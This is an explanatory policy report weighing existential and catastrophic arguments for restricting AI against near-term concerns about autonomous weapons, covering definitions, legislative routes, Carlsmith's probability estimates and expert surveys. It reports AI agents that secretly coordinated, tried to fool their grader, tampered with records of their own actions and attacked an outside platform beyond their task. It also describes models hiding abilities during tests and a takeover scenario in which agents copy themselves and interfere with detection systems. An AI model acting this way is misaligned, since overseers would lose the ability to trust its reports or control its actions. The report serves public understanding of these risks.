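# Existential and Catastrophic Risk as Grounds for Restricting AI, Compared with Near-Term Military Concerns

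## The terms, the decision-makers and the question at issue

Legislators hear two kinds of argument for restricting artificial intelligence, often in the same briefing. The first is that advanced AI could kill everyone, permanently end human control over the future, or cause deaths on a mass scale. The second concerns particular military uses, especially weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In both debates, a restriction is any binding limit on building, releasing, exporting or using an AI system, from a testing requirement to a ban.

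In September 2026, officials in Washington disagreed over a warning of human extinction. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed such fears as a "doom loop", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). The Pentagon was then fighting Anthropic in court, after the company had demanded extra safeguards on military use of its models.

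That week raises two easily confused questions. What kind of danger justifies limiting an AI system, and what kind leads a legislature to act? The first answer depends on the evidence, the stakes and the drawbacks of the limit. The second also depends on who has the power to act and whether a bill has any way of becoming law. A legislature can therefore fail to act on a danger that justifies a limit, yet act promptly on a smaller one because it clearly falls within one committee's remit.

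### Terms that are easy to confuse

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic if the survivors could rebuild. If people permanently lost the power to decide how they live, that would be existential even if nobody died.

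Politicians switch between the terms "existential" and "catastrophic" risk. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, answered the September warnings about extinction by pointing to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Such a bill might help against both dangers, but a senator can support it with only the smaller one in mind. Several laws also set their own thresholds for catastrophe, so the word's meaning can vary between statutes.

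Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy whether their main worry is misuse of AI, accidents or loss of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and the operators can still correct the fault once they find it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

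The House of Lords Library, drawing on an international scientific report of 2025, divides loss of control into a passive and an active form. In the passive form, people stop exercising proper oversight. This may happen because the system's decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, because people trust it too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. In the active form, the system undermines control, for instance by hiding its abilities during a test. Misuse and loss of control overlap if somebody built the system to resist interference. Better testing catches many accidents, and checks on customers hinder misuse, but a system that underperforms on purpose during testing could go undetected, and checks on customers would not address the problem.

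An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Diplomats speak of "lethal autonomous weapons". The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive sorts weapons mainly by the role of the operator, and the sophistication of the machine counts for less:

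- With a "human in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles work this way: a person picks the target and the missile finds its own way there.
- With a "human on the loop", an operator monitors the weapon and can halt an attack.
- With a "human out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention at all.

A drone is a vehicle with nobody aboard. If a pilot steers it by radio and picks every target, it is not an autonomous weapon, and an autonomous weapon need not fly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* treats the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon itself, whatever delivers the explosive. If that is correct, inspectors would need to examine software rather than count drones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what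 "autonomous weapons" means, and international forums have no common definition either. The US definition is under revision, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive that contains it.

The last distinction is between limits on a model and limits on its use. A limit on a model applies to the system itself, however its owner intends to use it. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu has a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". A limit on use forbids certain applications or attaches conditions to them. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British government's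 2023 white paper also set principles for the use of AI without restricting the technology itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about use as well. The company wanted conditions, while the department wanted the software "for all lawful purposes".

### Three cases

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills several million people. This is a catastrophe caused by misuse. It is not existential, because humanity survives and keeps its long-term potential, and it does not involve loss of control, because the model did what its users asked. If the same pathogen had leaked from a laboratory that was using AI to develop vaccines, the same number of people would have died, but the cause would have been an accident.

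Suppose that a swarm of several thousand armed drones attacks a city. A swarm is not necessarily autonomous. These drones are autonomous weapons if a commander marked an area on a map and the software picked the targets inside it, but not if operators chose each building. The definition of misuse is harder to apply, since a terrorist group plainly misuses the technology, while an army may be using the weapon exactly as its makers intended. The attack was an accident if the commander sent the swarm against an airfield and a sensor fault caused it to strike the city instead. If the swarm then did not respond to any order to return, there was a loss of control, but a local one that ends when the batteries run out, so loss of control is not always existential. Whether the attack was catastrophic depends on the number of deaths.

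The gradual handover is the hardest case to classify. Ministries, banks and armed forces pass one decision after another to AI systems, because the systems are quicker and rivals are doing the same, until nobody can check the results or take the decisions back. There is no attack, and there may be no deaths. The handover matches the Library's passive form of loss of control, but for a long time it does not meet the strict definition, because the systems are doing what their operators want. It meets that definition only when people try to change course and find that they cannot. It becomes existential if the loss of control is drastic and permanent, though the change may have no clear date.

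### Who decides

In the US Congress, a bill's subject normally determines which committee considers it first. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees handle defence. Cruz's Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation houses the government's own AI safety researchers. In the House, the Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put that centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which claims the broadest jurisdiction of any committee that writes authorizing laws, has taken up biological risk, and its *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) records a session on AI and biosecurity.

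Armed Services would therefore handle the swarm, and at least one committee has shown an interest in the pandemic. No committee is obviously responsible for the gradual handover. The Federation of American Scientists sees this as a general mismatch, because institutions are organized by sector and AI risks cut across sectors. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which would bring the subject under one panel. Solender found wide support for the idea, but also private complaints that the panel could clash with existing committees over jurisdiction.

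Defence also has a route into law that most subjects lack. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises defence programmes, while Congress supplies the money separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Each Armed Services Committee drafts its own version, typically with a report that can direct officials to do something by a set date. Such directions do not bind in law, but agencies generally follow them.
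2. Members may amend the bill on the floor of each chamber.
3. Negotiators, mostly from the two committees, settle the differences.
4. Both chambers vote on one identical text, which then goes to the President.

By 2025, Congress had enacted a defence authorization for 64 consecutive fiscal years, and it has since passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026. *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi, 2020) contrasts the regular passage of defence authorizations with the collapse of the same process for other subjects. Because the NDAA reliably passes, members add many measures that belong to other committees. A standalone proposal needs floor time and usually 60 Senate votes to end debate. If it is added to the NDAA, it has to survive the negotiation, after which few members will vote down a year's defence policy over one section they dislike. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization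 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has nine divisions, including a water resources act and a forests act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

A stand-alone bill on AI safety has had more difficulty. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election. But inclusion in the NDAA doesn't guarantee that a provision will become law. Negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber has already passed, and their explanatory statement then lists it among those not adopted. Reporting duties on autonomous weapons are among the provisions that negotiators have kept.

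State legislatures can act without waiting for Congress, unless a federal law overrides theirs. California has enacted rules for independent auditors who evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). But states cannot decide which weapons the Pentagon fields.

In the United Kingdom, ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, and most bills that become law are theirs. A member of either House who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. It must pass the same stages as a government bill, but the Commons normally gives such bills only thirteen Fridays in a session. A ballot decides who gets priority on those days, and opponents can often stop a bill by talking until the time runs out. Few private members' bills pass without the government's support, though a bill that fails can still force ministers to state a position. The House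 of Lords Library noted in January 2026 that the country had no AI-specific legislation, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members have debated the subject since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member, including a military power, can block a text that every other member wants. If a text does pass, the states most likely to own the weapons have at least tacitly accepted it. The CCW deals with weapons, so a limit on training frontier models would need another forum.

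### Where AI stands in December 2026

Frontier models now write software, analyse large bodies of data and work as agents that carry out chains of actions with little supervision. They are improving rapidly but unevenly. The Federation of American Scientists says that they perform strongly on some tasks and fail significantly on others, and that there is often a gap between their performance in tests and in real conditions.

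In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, though some of the necessary abilities were improving. By September BNN Bloomberg was reporting cases of AI agents that had gone rogue and hacked external systems. The Korea Daily reported that Senator Josh Hawley had formally demanded details of an incident in which an OpenAI model allegedly hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the Commerce Department's AI centre, wrote in September that recent progress had persuaded him of a meaningful risk.

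The armed forces are acting while the argument continues. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, so commercial AI is already part of secret defence work. Congress has less time than either debate seems to need, because any bill it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

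## The argument that advanced AI could end or permanently disempower humanity

The existential argument is mainly about loss of control. Its supporters expect companies to build very capable systems whose goals differ from what people intended, and they think such systems would have practical reasons to take power and keep it. Hatred of humans does not come into it. The argument has five premises:

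1. People will build AI that outperforms them at most tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion.
2. They will have no reliable way of setting the goals of such systems, or of checking them.
3. Systems with the wrong goals would tend to gain power and resist correction.
4. Such systems could succeed, despite everything people did to stop them.
5. The loss of human control would be permanent.

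A system's "goal" here is the outcome its behaviour steers towards, whether or not it has feelings. Researchers call a system misaligned if that outcome differs from what its makers or users intended.

The best-known attempt to quantify the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It divides the argument into six premises, gives each a probability and estimates the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI safety. The report also lists many reasons for doubt, which sceptics can use.

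### Whether people will build it, and when

Human ability is probably not the upper limit for AI. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs about two billion cycles in that time, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Companies also have commercial reasons to build systems that make and carry out plans. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that collections of narrow tools might do most of the valuable work instead. There is now less reason to think so, because frontier models routinely work as agents.

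A few authors deny that machines could ever become capable enough to end or disempower humanity, but most of the dispute is about when they could. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI that a company would choose alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They rely on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3.

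The group's dates have also moved a good deal. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

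The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They used the term to mean rapid AI-driven improvement that produces systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That date is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2027, because an AI that can replace AI researchers may arrive well before one that can do everybody's job.

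Many people who use AI at work don't expect it to become powerful enough to end or disempower humanity. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agrees with one such user's complaint, acknowledging that present models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how much work they can take over. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

The date matters a great deal for planning a law but much less for the argument. Carlsmith notes that the main reasoning does not depend on any particular decade. Even Erdil's median for full automation falls thirty years before Carlsmith's deadline, so someone who accepts Erdil's estimates can expect more time to prepare but has no reason to reject the first premise.

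### Setting and checking its goals

Developers train a frontier model by rewarding outputs that score well and adjusting the model to produce more of them, so they do not write its goals into it directly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may be a poor substitute for the real aim. A simulated gardener, whose reward depended on seeing no dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Second, a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. In a setting with plenty of keys, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests.

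A large model's goals are also difficult to check, because researchers still cannot read them from its inner workings and rely heavily on tests of its behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats "situational awareness" as a precondition of the danger. This means that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A misaligned system that could tell the difference might behave well only during tests.

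Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the argument succeeds, replies that the gardener and the key collector were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad grants that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, but the argument requires a system so indifferent to people that it would accept their permanent disempowerment to achieve something else.

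GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what a model says when asked, which can differ from what models do, as OpenAI found in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided the work and tried to fool the software that would mark their answers. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, mainly to learn how the marking worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks.

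This answers one part of Thorstad's objection, because these were advanced models that knew what their task allowed and went beyond it anyway. It does not answer the more important part. The agents were trying to get a passing mark, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they would have harmed people to get one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did tamper with records of their own actions, which people might also have read, but they were trying to deceive the automatic marker.

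The investigation was limited because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, and because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Still, the behaviour was not unique to one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers.

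Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much comfort to take from the generally good behaviour of present models. Paul Christiano, whose warning in September is mentioned above, has since joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In 2021, Carlsmith gave this premise only a 40 per cent probability, partly because ordinary testing should expose many faults and companies have reasons not to release a system they cannot trust.

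### Whether it would seek power

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, published an essay about the incident, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). One reader of the essay suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description. Perhaps the systems were simply trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. This explanation attributes milder motives to the agents, but it also describes the mechanism behind the third premise.

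Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a system cannot finish any task if somebody has switched it off. Systems with very different goals should therefore tend to pursue the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as:

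Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward in the present state. V\*(*s*, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from that state onwards if it acted as well as possible. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the reward schemes the agent might have. The formula subtracts the present reward because power concerns the future, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state is powerful if an agent in it can expect to do well under many reward schemes.

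Turner and colleagues prove that, across all the ways of shuffling rewards among states, a state with more options is the better choice at least as often as a state with fewer. Being switched off leaves an agent the fewest options. Suppose switching off leads to one final state, staying on gives a choice of three others, and only the final state's reward matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on.

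Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics, but thinks it falls far short of establishing the premise. Power can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it. Most people could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if they were sure of escaping, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent could also pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses its own. The existential argument depends on the claim that AI would pursue that much power, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

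Thorstad also objects to counting reward schemes at all, because an AI's goals are not chosen at random. Someone who helps an old woman across the road could have had values that favoured robbing or murdering her, and there are many more harmful options than helpful ones, but that does not make the person's decency a matter of luck. In another example, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward schemes then favour entering Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour.

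These objections seriously weaken the theorem as support for the premise. But Thorstad is criticizing a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents", and Carlsmith's argument requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. Similarly, very few people want to rule a country by force, but some have done it. A defender of the argument can therefore drop the claim that most possible goals lead to power-seeking, and claim instead that imperfect training will sometimes produce a system with far-reaching aims and too little restraint in pursuing them. This claim is more plausible, but it gives the argument less support, because if only a few systems go wrong, the others may help people contain them.

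The July incident supports the modest form of the premise. According to Greenblatt, some agents joined the attack to obtain login credentials or shared infrastructure, which would be useful for many goals. The evidence for self-preservation is weaker, because agents recruited "sacrificial" volunteers who deliberately ended their own runs so that the group could learn how the marking worked. None of this behavior came close to an attempt to take control of humanity.

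### Whether it could succeed

Carlsmith lists ways a misaligned system might gain power. It could copy itself, break into computers, earn or steal money, pay or persuade people to work for it, and take over automated factories or weapons. It would not need to be better than people at all of these. However, a system that outperforms the best individuals might not outperform large organisations that have AI of their own, and building factories or running experiments takes time and attracts attention.

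Cotra describes a route to AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents secretly set up copies of themselves on the company's computers and interfere with the systems that should detect them. Staff do not notice and keep supplying computing power and training better models, which the agents recruit. The company hands more and more of its work to these systems, and in time governments and armed forces depend on them too. Cotra thinks the July incident was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a takeover, and expects agents to be capable of the first step within another six months. The later steps are conjecture, and each gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

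In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general case against this premise. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, and argue that people can limit its power without solving the problem of goals. Engineers already do this with other dangerous technology by restricting access, monitoring behaviour and building in fail-safes. Organisations also adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A system that pursued its instructions recklessly would fail visibly on small jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

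This is persuasive about systems in ordinary use, but the July incident happened earlier, before any customer could lose confidence in the product. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. The kind of monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may well work, but OpenAI did not have it working in this case. In the narrower sense used here, this was a loss of control for a few days. Activity on the agents' main message board declined as their runs ended, so we can learn little from the incident about whether people could stop a system that tried to keep running.

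The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shared the view noted above that AI could not yet undermine human control but was gaining some of the abilities needed to do so. It also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. The Hugging Face attack five months later seems to support the report's view that these abilities are improving, but it does not show that AI can now undermine human control.

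Carlsmith expects warnings too, and expects people to respond to them, as several countries did when they cut back nuclear power after accidents. Societies have also largely avoided human cloning. But a correction may come too late if progress is very fast, and safer designs may lose out if they are more expensive or less capable. A system might also behave well for years after release, until open resistance was worth the risk. Patel's interview with Christiano gives a more immediate estimate of a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This estimate is only about ability, and a system could have that power without ever using it.

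### Whether the loss would be permanent

Extinction would be permanent. Disempowerment is less obviously so, since people have overthrown rulers before. It could be expected to last because an AI system that had taken power to protect its goals would have the same motive to prevent people from taking power back. It could keep copies of itself in many places, and unlike a human dictator, it would not grow old.

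People might instead settle for a compromise in which AI systems control some things and humans control others. Carlsmith considers this possible but doubts that it would be stable, because systems with long-term aims would still have reasons to seek more control. Another, philosophical objection is that very intelligent beings may come to recognise what is right, so a future under their control might be good. Carlsmith is unconvinced. A program whose purpose is to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even if it understands what people mean by a good move.

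Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, but he thinks people should choose that deliberately, and a takeover would remove the choice.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises. His first two correspond to the first premise above, and his fifth includes permanence. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true, so his 40 per cent for the fifth is the chance of permanent disempowerment if misaligned AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage.

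| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
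| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. Because the figures are multiplied together, changing one of them changes the total by the same proportion. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first premise certain gets 7.9 per cent, and someone who also treats the second as certain gets 9.9 per cent. Doubling the probability of the third premise alone, to 80 per cent, gives 10.3 per cent. A reader convinced by Thorstad might cut the fourth from 65 to 10 per cent, which lowers the total to 0.8 per cent. Faster AI progress therefore raises the total less than one might expect. The premises in the middle of the table leave the most room for disagreement and have the least evidence.

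The method has known weaknesses. People hesitate to give any statement a probability above 90 per cent, and six premises at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. But the product is a lower bound, because catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for this. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Carlsmith also admits to broader doubts, because such specific visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people Carlsmith discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

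In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent but gave no new figures for the separate premises. Carlsmith's most recent statement, in the 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is vaguer, putting the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future at "double-digit". This figure has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to power-seeking AI, so it does not show how far the original estimate has risen.

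### Losing control step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same result could happen without a takeover, and without any system deceiving its operators or seeking power. It is the most developed account of the gradual handover in the third case above.

This argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who can refuse to work. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI can do the work, collect the revenue and fight the wars, these institutions can carry on without most of the population, and they lose one of their main reasons to look after people. The effects also spread from one institution to another. For example, companies that rely on AI can use their wealth to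 push for laws that make it easier to replace workers.

One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can tell them to protect human interests. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal rights would protect people who had lost the economic and political power that makes others respect those rights. They may be underestimating voters, who have often won protection from market forces. Rich countries also support many people who do not work, but past experience gives little guidance on whether they would continue if hardly anyone worked.

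Better methods of setting an AI's goals would reduce the danger of a takeover, but they would not stop a gradual handover of control and could even speed it up, because people delegate more to systems they trust. The July incident also provides little evidence about a gradual handover. More relevant signs would be a fall in the share of income that comes from work, or public decisions that officials could no longer explain or reverse.

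### What AI researchers think

No experiment can settle the argument, so people often turn to surveys of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, reports one of the largest, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They were asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

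Another group of respondents was asked how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording, or chance differences between the groups, must have affected the answers. Most of the researchers the team contacted did not reply, and those who did were experts in building AI, with no proven skill at forecasting its effects on society. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is common in the field, but not that any particular probability is correct.

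In April 2026 *Nature* reported a much lower figure, from a survey in which 3 per cent of AI researchers named extinction as their top worry. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the 3 per cent figure measures researchers' priorities, not how many of them think extinction is possible. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance and thinks mass disinformation almost certain could reasonably name disinformation as their top worry.

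Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this objection out formally and find its first steps weak. For instance, they find no evidence for the critics' claim that warnings of extinction have drawn investment into AI, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the critics are right about the distraction, all five premises could still be true.

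Individual experts differ far more than the medians suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as seeing a 50 per cent chance of disaster if the companies press ahead as fast as they can. To find the source of such differences, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break speakers' reasoning in a large collection of podcast interviews into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, as they have with earlier inventions, while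 Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second attempt with a superintelligence.

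## Catastrophes short of extinction

Someone who rejects every premise about loss of control can still think that AI might help a terrorist kill a hundred thousand people. That kind of harm lies between human extinction and ordinary product harm, such as a chatbot giving a patient bad medical advice. Courts can deal with ordinary product harm afterward, because the victim can sue and the company or its insurer can pay. But no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the case for acting in advance is much stronger for catastrophes.

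### Why misuse already counts as a security issue

Governments have long experience of this kind of harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) analyses it with a formula common in national security work:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people who might attack, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm. Officials can say something definite about all three for an attack on a water company's computers. They know which states and gangs attack such systems, they can inspect the software, and engineers can estimate how long the water supply would be cut off. AI may increase all three, but the problem remains familiar.

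The formula works less well for loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists notes that threat and vulnerability may then be hard to tell apart, because poor oversight of a powerful system could turn the system itself into the threat. Officials would also be looking for a kind of threat that nobody has encountered before.

Existing agencies are also responsible for dealing with misuse. In the United States, the FBI investigates biological attacks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) sets security rules for classified and military networks. Britain has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A warning about hackers therefore goes to an office with staff, money and legal powers, whatever its officials think about superintelligence.

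### Biological and chemical weapons

An attacker who wants a biological or chemical weapon has to choose an agent, obtain materials, make enough of the agent in a usable form and release it, all without attracting attention. A language model can help most with reading and planning, such as by explaining scientific papers to a non-specialist or suggesting why an experiment failed. It cannot supply controlled materials or hands-on laboratory skill, or hide a laboratory from the police.

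The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo showed how hard it is in practice to cause mass casualties with biological or chemical weapons. It had money, trained scientists and its own facilities, but its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured many more, which was terrible but far short of mass destruction. Chemical weapons harm only people exposed to the released agent, so mass casualties require large quantities. Most AI testing has concentrated on biology because an infectious pathogen can spread from person to person.

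Written tests suggest that models have much of the knowledge a novice lacks. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, published by Jasper Götting and colleagues in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model got 44 per cent right, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, to test how much the model helped. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections.

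Making a weapon takes more than a good plan, and a trial of practical work gave a less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

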